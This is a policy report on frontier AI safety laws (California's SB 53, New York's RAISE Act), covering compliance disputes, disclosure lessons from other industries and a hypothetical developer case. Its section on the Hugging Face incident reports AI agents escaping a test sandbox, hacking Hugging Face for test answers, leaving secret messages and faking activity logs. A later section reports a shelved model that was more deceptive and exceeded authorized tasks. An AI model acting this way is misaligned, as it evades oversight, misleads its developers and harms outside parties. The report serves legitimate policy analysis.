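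Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The institute notes that each would do so only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Those conditions might never be met, so a company can sincerely support such a pause without ever having to stop.

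### Breaches admitted and alleged

The clearest breaches on record are small ones that a company reported itself. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic (2026) listed ways it had fallen short of the letter of that policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had changed the tasks in a test of autonomy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they might have underestimated what it could do. In one area, the tests were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. Its new policy doubled the time between tests to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

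A company that published such a list about its SB 53 framework today would be giving the attorney general evidence against it. Fear of a fine could discourage this kind of honesty, although the act reduces that risk by tying the penalty to the severity of the violation.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first model rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released it without safeguards that the company's own framework required against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

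The dispute is over one line of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the main risk categories, OpenAI is to "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report", a document showing that the model will not cause severe harm by itself. GPT-5.3-Codex had High capabilities in one of those categories, so the Midas Project concluded that OpenAI owed the report. But the line appears in a table as the response to the danger of long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI argued that it needed the extra safeguards only for a model with both high cyber ability and long-range autonomy, and that this model lacked the autonomy. It acknowledged the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report published with the model.

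The sentence names only one condition, which supports the Midas Project, but its place in the table supports OpenAI, because a response to long-range autonomy makes most sense for models that have it. OpenAI's defense is weaker because it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, relying on substitute tests and expert judgment, and because it published its clarification together with the model in question. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who found the text unambiguous, objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor changed it before the release.

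Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and by early December 2026 no ruling or penalty had become public. A week after Nolan's article, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The investigation he discussed concerned sexualized images made with xAI's chatbot, not a safety framework.

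A similar complaint would now face another obstacle. The disputed line comes from OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, but on May 28, 2026, the company announced its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026). Someone who found a breach of the Preparedness Framework today would first have to convince the attorney general that it still counts as part of OpenAI's framework under SB 53. They could argue that it does, because OpenAI states that the two documents together describe its practices.

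### The Hugging Face incident and the reporting rule

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had been breached, and five days later OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. During an internal test of hacking ability, the models had escaped from a closed test environment and, without anyone telling them to, broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that it was far from clear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the incident. They considered the law's conditions on models that deceive their developer, the only reporting conditions the incident might have met. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every means they could find to finish the task. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed this test to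 measure hacking, not deception. The condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took a more certain view, reporting that the act expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, because the exclusion covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior". Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, gave the state's view at a legislative hearing on August 10, saying that the incident fell below the threshold.

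More evidence came out later that month, after the office had given its answer. According to Mission Local, METR found that the AI agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes it much easier to argue that the models deceived their developer, so the main remaining doubt is whether the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53. On her page about the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), she says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the reporting threshold. As a result, she argues, much of what people know about recent losses of control comes from what companies chose to disclose. At the August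 hearing, she had said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Companies voluntarily disclosed a good deal. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said its models had also breached real systems during tests. But voluntary disclosure has gaps. Mission Local describes another incident, in May, in which agents took over a German website. It became public only when Reuters linked it to OpenAI months later. If SB 53 did not require a report, OpenAI would break no reporting duty by staying silent about such an incident.

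The Hugging Face incident doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI violated its framework, because a company can follow its safety procedures and still have an accident. To judge whether OpenAI complied, an investigator would need to know what the company had noticed and how it had responded. OpenAI let two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the incident, but they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their inquiry covered June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May.

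The Iowa Attorney General (2026) joined counterparts from other states in a letter to OpenAI on August 4, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the company. Bonta was monitoring AI companies' compliance with laws including those on consumer protection, data security and privacy, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. The article also mentions a binding agreement that OpenAI signed in 2025, when Bonta's office cleared its corporate restructuring, which includes security commitments and an internal committee to review each model. Bonta may therefore be able to enforce some of OpenAI's promises without relying on SB 53.

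### Models that developers held back

OpenAI's conduct later that summer is the best evidence that a framework can restrain a developer. In August, OpenAI found that Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some work on the model. Axios reported that it also stopped two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. OpenAI said that its stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model.

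OpenAI did less well at updating the framework. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to do so before any of its models reached the Critical level. On August 18, 2026, it told reporters that it was still rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. If Astra already had the abilities that OpenAI confirmed two weeks later, the company missed its target. But it had written "we expect", which is weaker than a promise, and it applied the existing rules for a Critical model in the meantime.

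OpenAI then went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On September 28 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

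A company that treated its safety standards as publicity would be unlikely to shelve a planned product in a very competitive market, as OpenAI did. However, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it still had a strong new model to sell, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. The attorney general was also investigating the company at the time, and the public was unusually alarmed about AI. Jain referred to company standards, which may be stricter than anything in a published framework. If they are, SB 53 and other laws that enforce published promises would not have required OpenAI to hold the model back.

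Anthropic has kept some specific promises too. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold at which its policy required such an analysis. Anthropic also says it applied the stricter safeguards when tests left it unsure whether a model had reached a threshold.

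### What departing safety staff say

Several people who worked on safety at these companies have left with a more pessimistic view. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported his resignation and the views of Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science and put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models to be low-risk. According to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026), many of Coxon's former colleagues quickly agreed with his warning.

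OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, mentions concerns that this would dilute oversight. The Preparedness Framework gives the main decisions to the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership, so dissolving the team did not necessarily break a promise. It could make OpenAI's promises harder to keep, though, if the people who took over the work have less time or expertise for it.

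By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* by Digital Market Reports. Robinson's criticism is especially important because outsiders depend on these reports to compare what OpenAI does with what it promised.

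Coxon and Robinson were criticizing their companies' judgment and culture, and a company can have poor judgment without violating its framework. Current employees have raised similar concerns. On November 24 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at both companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

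## What have disclosure and self-written rules achieved in other industries?

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to show whether it makes AI safer. Other industries have decades of experience with similar laws. Public reporting has probably changed how some factories and restaurants behave, but by less than early studies suggested. Laws that make factories plan for their own risks have reduced pollution, at least for some years. American regulators have punished companies for breaking their own privacy policies, but those policies have grown longer and harder to read.

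### Reporting toxic releases

In 1984 a disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required U.S. factories to report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. The government publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory, which sets no limits on releases. The idea was to give neighbors, consumers and environmental activists the information they needed to pressure polluters, according to The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012).

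The first reports shocked some managers, who learned that their company was among the country's worst polluters. Reported releases fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994, according to *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005). But factories across the country started reporting at the same time, so it is hard to know what they would have done without the inventory.

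Bui linked oil refineries' reports of their toxic releases to census data on each plant. The refineries had become much cleaner, but much of the improvement was a by-product of legal limits on other pollutants, because spending to meet those limits also reduced toxic releases. Earlier studies had found that share prices fell when companies reported high releases. When Bui corrected for all the companies' figures coming out at the same time, the effect on oil companies was no longer statistically significant. She concluded that disclosure had most probably worked through state and local governments, which used the data.

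Factories also supplied the figures themselves. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared these figures with readings from the Environmental Protection Agency's pollution monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the readings. They also checked the figures against Benford's law, a pattern in many sets of real measurements where 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit the pattern, which suggests that plants were reporting these two heavily regulated chemicals inaccurately.

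Companies may also improve the published number without reducing the danger. Some states made the inventory easier to use by selecting and distributing the data on local plants. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp found in *Information Disclosure Policy* that this reduced the total weight of chemicals released but had little effect on health risks. A later federal program required power plants that emitted more than 25,000 tons of greenhouse gases to report their emissions. Companies that owned plants on both sides of that threshold cut emission rates at the plants that had to report, but rates at their other plants rose by 25 to 60 percent, according to research described in the Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants*. An AI developer could do something similar under SB 53, which requires public reports on released models but keeps summaries of the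 risks from internal use confidential.

### Restaurant grades

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene letter grades to display where customers could see them. Five years later the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, that customers had become more responsive to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20 percent. Their study became the standard example of successful disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since introduced grades, and people cited the illness finding in 61 percent of the policy debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified.

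Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They also looked at digestive illnesses that don't come from food, such as ulcers, because cleaner kitchens should not affect them. In outline, the calculation was:

Effect of grades = (change in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles − change in the rest of California) − (the same difference for other digestive illnesses)

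In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho and colleagues reproduced the result and extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. The longer record showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994, well before grading began. Using Jin and Leslie's method, they found almost the same apparent effect in Southern California counties that had not changed their grading. They also found that Jin and Leslie's statistical model, unlike the calculation above, assumed that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they dropped that assumption and used Southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared.

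In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion for California as a whole but acknowledged that the decline was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That could explain improvements from 1998 onward, but not a decline that began in 1994.

Ho and colleagues did not test the findings about inspection scores and customers, and later evidence suggests that customers do respond to scores. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores online reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent, compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning reduced it by a further 9 percent, and restaurants with a warning were less likely to get a second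 one. Disclosure can therefore change what customers and restaurants do, though the evidence that it reduced hospitalizations is weak.

Public inspectors, not restaurants, decide these grades, but research cited by the Transparency Policy Project still found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors in New York. Under SB 53, by contrast, the AI developer runs the tests and reports the results itself.

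### Making companies write their own plans

SB 53 also makes large developers write a safety plan and follow it. Legal scholars call this approach management-based regulation. Older kinds of rule either tell companies which equipment or methods to use or limit the harm they can cause. Management-based regulation instead requires each company to study its own risks and decide how to control them. In an influential 2003 article, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued that this makes most sense when companies differ too much for one rule to fit them all and when the regulator can't easily measure the harm.

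Both conditions seem to apply to AI. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that the technology is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules to be the main form of control. But they warn that without continuing oversight, companies may just "go through the motions", writing plans that change nothing, so they want some kind of audit as well as plans.

The best evidence comes from laws in 14 states that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 plants across the country and compared those that had to plan with those that did not. Plants that had to plan were more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place, and they reduced their toxic releases more. The additional reduction was about 30 percent, but it lasted only about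 six years after a law took effect.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of state pollution-prevention programs, found a smaller effect of about 12 percent. Releases fell by 24 percent in the states that adopted programs early, but by only 5 percent in those that adopted them late. *Does Pollution Prevention Reduce Toxic Releases?* found that pollution-prevention techniques reduced releases substantially, but that the effect disappeared within four to five years unless the plant kept adopting new ones. A likely reason is that factories make the cheapest improvements first.

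These planning laws were weaker than SB 53 in one way. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, explain that Massachusetts's 1989 law required firms to write plans but not to follow them. Industry agreed to it to avoid a ban on some chemicals. However, a state-authorized planner had to certify that each plan met the law's criteria, whereas nobody has to certify an AI developer's framework.

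One explanation for why plans nobody had to follow still reduced pollution is that cutting waste often saves money. Coglianese and Nash describe a wood products plant that adopted a formal environmental management system and found a way to recycle its wood chips, which reduced both waste and costs. A planning duty can lead managers to notice savings like this. But Larkfield, the invented developer, already knows that its filter isn't ready, and waiting ten weeks would cost it sales. A law that works by helping companies find profitable improvements will do less when safety is expensive.

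Accidents at chemical plants are a closer parallel to catastrophic AI risk. Since 1990, federal law has required large chemical facilities to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophic accident could happen, and write and carry out a plan to prevent one. Serious accidents are rare, so it is hard to measure whether such plans prevent them. One British study that Coglianese and Nash review found that sites with environmental management systems had better record-keeping and training than similar sites without them, but no fewer accidents. Most of the research they review links these systems to lower pollution, but many of the companies adopted them voluntarily and may have cared more about the environment to begin with.

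The effect of enforcement also depends on what regulators can check. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* found that companies responded to fees and penalties only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. If AI developers respond the same way, fines for breaking a safety framework would probably most affect promises that outsiders can test, such as a limit on how often a filter fails.

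### Holding companies to their privacy policies

United States federal law forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Since the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has treated a broken privacy promise as deception, although no general federal law requires companies to publish a privacy policy. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. In its first internet privacy case, in 1998, it accused the web-hosting company GeoCities of sharing personal details that the company had promised not to share without permission.

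The FTC usually can't fine a company the first time it breaks such a promise. Instead, it negotiates an order that typically lasts 20 years, and a company that violates the order can face large penalties. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, for violating it. SB 53 allows a fine for the first breach but caps it at $1 million per violation.

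The FTC has also acted against companies that later changed their promises. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold the reading program Hooked on Phonics, of renting out customer data despite a promise not to share it. The company had later rewritten its policy and applied the new version to data it had already collected, which the FTC considered unfair. Larkfield could argue that its case is different because, if it weakens its framework on March 14 and releases Lark 5 the next day, no customer will have bought the model in reliance on the old promise.

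This kind of enforcement, like a duty to follow a safety framework, gives companies a reason to promise less. California partly addressed this problem in 2003 with a law that requires commercial websites to post a privacy policy if they collect personal information from Californians. The law also prohibits them from violating that policy knowingly or through serious carelessness. California thus combined a duty to publish with a duty to comply more than twenty years before SB 53, but it left companies largely free to decide how much privacy to offer.

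*Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos et al., 2021) examined more than a million privacy policies from over 130,000 websites. Over two decades, the policies doubled in length, and the typical one became a full school grade harder to read. Many also failed to mention common tracking technologies. These findings are consistent with lawyers writing policies mainly to avoid liability, but FTC enforcement may not be the cause, because websites also began collecting more data and newer privacy laws require longer explanations. A longer policy also doesn't necessarily promise less, so the evidence suggests but doesn't prove that companies made their commitments vaguer.

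The FTC at first relied on companies' promises, but from 2005 it also brought cases against companies whose data security it considered poor enough to be unfair to consumers, whatever they had promised. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld its authority to bring such cases. SB 53 has no equivalent minimum standard that a developer with a weak framework would have to meet.

### What California's experts took from tobacco

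Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice after vetoing SB 1047. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025, while lawmakers were still working on SB 53. They recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", but neither supported nor opposed any particular bill.

One of their main examples was tobacco. By the 1950s, researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and cigarette companies' own research confirmed the harm, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The pack warnings required from 1966 were a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied against stronger warnings, and weak federal rules overrode stricter state efforts. Much of the companies' internal evidence came out only through lawsuits. In 1998 the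 four largest manufacturers agreed to a settlement with 52 states and territories that would cost them more than $200 billion over its first 25 years.

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that companies should have to disclose what they know about the risks of their products. But "transparency alone is insufficient", because a company can mislead the public even when good evidence is available, so someone independent must also check its claims. They reached a similar conclusion about energy companies, whose scientists predicted global warming quite accurately while the companies publicly emphasized doubt.

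The report avoids accusing AI developers of behaving like tobacco companies, and many developers have published warnings about their own technology. The comparison is also limited because tobacco companies hid their research, so their history is better evidence of the damage done by secrecy than of what a good disclosure law could have achieved. In the report's three short examples of successful regulation (pesticide controls, building codes and seat belts), the government set requirements for the product itself instead of relying on disclosure.

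### When does disclosure change behavior?

Restaurant grades work under favorable conditions. Customers can understand a letter in a window and easily eat somewhere else, and the dirty restaurant loses money when they do. The toxics inventory was harder to understand, and people living near a factory couldn't easily move away. It probably had the most effect when state and local governments used the data, because they had the expertise to read it and the power to act. For disclosure to work, the information has to be accurate, and someone, though not necessarily the general public, has to be able to understand it and respond in a way that hurts the company.

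AI developers' safety reports are hard for most customers to judge. Few people know whether a filter that fails in 14 of 100 attacks is dangerous or normal. Specialists can translate such results into simpler ratings, as the Future of Life Institute does with its letter grades. But the institute relies on public evidence and companies' own answers, whereas a restaurant inspector examines the kitchen in person.

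The greater problem is that customers and potential victims are mostly different people. Suppose a drug company uses Lark 5 for research and a terrorist uses it to make a biological weapon. The victims might never have used Larkfield's products. The drug company gains little from a better filter and might even prefer a weaker one, because filters sometimes block legitimate questions about biology. Pressure from customers could therefore make Larkfield less careful. Potential victims also can't protect themselves by refusing to buy Lark 5. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, individuals can't meaningfully "opt out" of AI's effects on society once its use is widespread.

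Customers have more reason to care about a model escaping human control than about the misuse of biology. A bank that lets an AI agent work inside its computer systems could be the first victim if the agent starts hacking them. Disclosure should therefore put more pressure on developers to prevent loss of control than to prevent this misuse.

Skilled employees can also hurt a developer by leaving for a rival, investors by selling their shares, and governments by canceling contracts or passing stricter laws. These groups have expertise and influence that most customers lack, but they need the information early enough to use it. Under SB 53, outsiders might first read about Lark 5's failed filter on the day Larkfield releases the model.

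Timing matters even more because a catastrophe may happen only once. A restaurant that gets a bad grade can lose customers, clean its kitchen and win them back, and inspectors return. Factories report their releases every year. A biological attack could kill thousands of people before a developer lost any customers over its safety record, and lawsuits would come even later. To prevent the first disaster, people would have to react to earlier warnings, such as poor test results and near misses, but SB 53 does not require developers to report most near misses.

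## What did New York's original bill forbid, and why was the ban removed?

A disclosure law prevents harm only if someone reacts to the information in time. In June 2025 New York's legislature voted for a more direct rule, a ban on releasing any frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A developer could not have escaped this ban by writing a weak safety framework or amending a strict one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act containing the ban in December 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to replace the act with a version of California's SB 53, which has no such ban. She signed the replacement in March 2026.

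### The ban and the duties around it

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version that both houses passed on June 12, 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model when this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This one-sentence ban appears under the heading "Transparency requirements", and *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the bill, called the bill "centrally a transparency bill".

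The original bill defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model as well as its release. Use for training, development, evaluation or complying with the law was exempt. A company could therefore have broken the ban by using a dangerous model internally, even if it never released it. In the amended act, "deploy" means only making a model available to others.

The bill defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whatever its revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* pointed out that this could include companies that train very large models but don't yet sell anything. The bill also covered some smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

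Two other duties supported the ban. Before deploying a model, a developer had to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also had to publish and implement a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. SB 53 lets a developer decide how much to promise, but New York's protocol had to describe "reasonable protections and procedures" that would "appropriately reduce the risk" if the developer carried them out successfully. The bill gave no figures for these standards, so a court would have had to decide what was reasonable or appropriate.

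Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. In the Assembly debate, one member asked about a plane crash that killed 87 people. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, replied that existing law dealt with liability after the fact, and that the threshold was meant to show developers which extreme cases they had to plan for.

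The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for each later one. At its recent rate, OpenAI takes in $30 million of revenue in less than seven hours. The bigger threat was that the attorney general could also ask a judge to take a model off the market. The bill didn't require developers to get approval before a release, and it gave members of the public no right to sue.

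### Did the developer's own tests decide?

Some summaries describe a narrower ban than the one the legislature passed. Transformer wrote that a company could not release a model if its own tests found an unreasonable risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* said developers would have to delay a release "if evaluations show" such a risk. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote in *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* that the ban applies to a model that "the developer determines" would create the risk.

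The ban included none of these conditions and depended only on how dangerous the release would be. Elsewhere, the bill required developers to describe in a detailed protocol how they would test for unreasonable risk, and to record the results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

This matters most when a developer tests badly. Under the bill's text, a company that released a dangerous model after careless tests, or none, would have broken the law. If the ban had depended on the developer's own findings, that company could have released the model lawfully, and every company would have had a reason not to test thoroughly. The text could also have helped a developer whose tests raised a false alarm, since the developer could still have released the model lawfully if the actual risk was reasonable. Test results would have been important evidence in court, but not conclusive.

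Transformer also called the ban a way of forcing companies to follow their own policies. The ban could have had that effect, but it was separate from a duty to follow those policies, so a developer could have ignored an unusually strict protocol without violating it.

Gluck's chart for the Future of Privacy Forum lists the ban under "Strict Liability", which is misleading. Strict liability makes people pay for harm however careful they were. A company that blasts rock with dynamite, for example, usually has to pay for damage to the neighbors' houses even if it took every precaution. The bill punished false statements only if the developer made them "knowingly", but the attorney general could enforce the ban without proving that the developer knew about the danger. In that respect the ban resembled strict liability. However, a developer whose precautions had made the risk reasonable would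 have had a complete defense. "Objective standard" is a better label, because the ban depended on how reasonable the risk was, whatever the developer believed.

*New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to determine what an unreasonable risk is. The attorney general would have chosen which cases to bring, and even the threat of a lawsuit can change a company's plans, but a court would have made the final decision. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", a problem that many laws share. With no earlier cases about frontier models, developers would have had little guidance until the first judgments.

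### The case against Larkfield

Suppose the original act is in force and Larkfield, the invented developer, releases Lark 5 on March 15 with a filter that testers got around in 14 of 100 attacks. Parts of the attorney general's case are easy to prove. Lark 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and $400 million in computing, and Larkfield sells it in New York. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone has been hurt, that Larkfield broke its own framework or that its executives knew the model was dangerous.

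It is harder to hold Larkfield responsible for what somebody else might do with the model. If a terrorist used Lark 5 to make a biological weapon, the terrorist would be an "intervening human actor". The bill counted harm by such a person only if it met all of these conditions:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
- The person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
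- A different design, better security or better safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

Larkfield's engineers expected to fix the filter within ten weeks, so the attorney general could easily show that better protection was possible. Larkfield would contest the first condition by arguing that its rival Corrigan was releasing a similar model on the same day, so a terrorist would have had the same help anyway. The substantial-factor test weakens this argument, because American courts developed it partly for cases where either of two causes would have been enough, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house. Someone who set one of the fires is still responsible, even though the other would have destroyed the house by itself.

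The attorney general would have the most trouble with the words "probable consequence". Almost nobody who uses Lark 5 will try to make a weapon, and the chance that any of them will succeed may be far below 50 percent. If "probable" means more likely than not, the attorney general would lose this case and nearly every other misuse case, because very few releases are likely to lead to a catastrophe. The attorney general would argue for a looser meaning, since courts sometimes call a result "probable" when it is a natural outcome rather than a freak accident. The looser meaning fits the ban's purpose better, because a ban on unreasonable *risks* would achieve little if it covered only disasters that were likely to happen, but the stricter meaning, which favors Larkfield, is more literal.

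Until three days before the vote, the bill's test was easier to meet. The New York State Senate's June 3 version required only that the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to inflict the harm. Larkfield's results, in which novices with Lark 5 did far better than novices without it, would have been strong evidence under that test. Neither test applied to a model that caused harm by itself, so the attorney general might have found it easier to bring a case about loss of control.

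The attorney general would also have to prove that the risk was unreasonable. A court might borrow a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 for negligence cases. In simple terms, it is unreasonable to skip a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss and P is how much the precaution reduces the probability of that loss. Suppose that waiting until mid-May would cost Larkfield $6.7 million, or 1 percent of two months' sales. For a disaster that costs $1 billion, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than 0.67 percentage points, or about 1 in 150. For an epidemic that costs $100 billion, a reduction of 1 in 15,000 is enough.

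Nobody can measure such small probabilities well, so expert witnesses for the two sides would probably disagree. The calculation also leaves out whatever good Lark 5 would do for its users in those two months. Corrigan's release helps Larkfield more here, because if terrorists could use Corrigan's model instead, waiting for the filter would prevent less harm. The attorney general would answer with Larkfield's own framework, in which the company had decided not to release such a model until no more than 1 attack in 100 succeeded.

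If the attorney general won, a court could fine Larkfield up to $10 million and order it to withdraw Lark 5 until the filter worked. The court might also treat the missing safeguards as a second violation, with a fine of up to $30 million. Deleting the promise on March 14 would not protect Larkfield from the ban, and Corrigan would have to meet the same standard even if it had never promised a filter. Waiting until May would greatly reduce Larkfield's legal risk, but a court could still find that a filter that fails in 1 of 100 attacks is too weak. But the state would probably not act before the release, because the bill did not require developers to send their test results to the state.

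### SB 1047 and the first veto

The ban came from California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the New York bill as inspired by SB 1047. Gluck notes that SB 1047 originally included the same prohibition, and the version that reached Newsom still had it. That version barred developers from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would "cause or materially enable" a critical harm, and New York's definition of critical harm uses the same words.

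The two bills also had similar requirements for a written safety and security protocol. Both required the developer to keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model was available, plus five years. According to the summary on the legislative database LegiPlex, SB 1047 also required a developer to have the ability to shut a model down completely before starting to train it. New York's bill had no such requirement.

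In his veto message, Newsom agreed that developers needed safety protocols and that the state should not wait for a catastrophe to act. But he argued that SB 1047 left out smaller models and so could give the public a false sense of security. He objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using AI in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He worried about holding back useful innovation and wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

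Newsom did not single out the release ban. His complaint about size can't fully explain the veto, because a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold of 10^26 operations. The main difference was how much each bill required of companies above that threshold. The California State Assembly's analysis called SB 53 "narrower than its predecessor" and a "light-touch approach".

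### What lawmakers cut before the vote

Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced their bill in March 2025. Bores said he was responding to AI companies' failure to honor the spirit of their 2023 promises to the White House. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), he wrote in a memo that AI companies needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, avoid firing employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The release ban was in the bill but not on this list.

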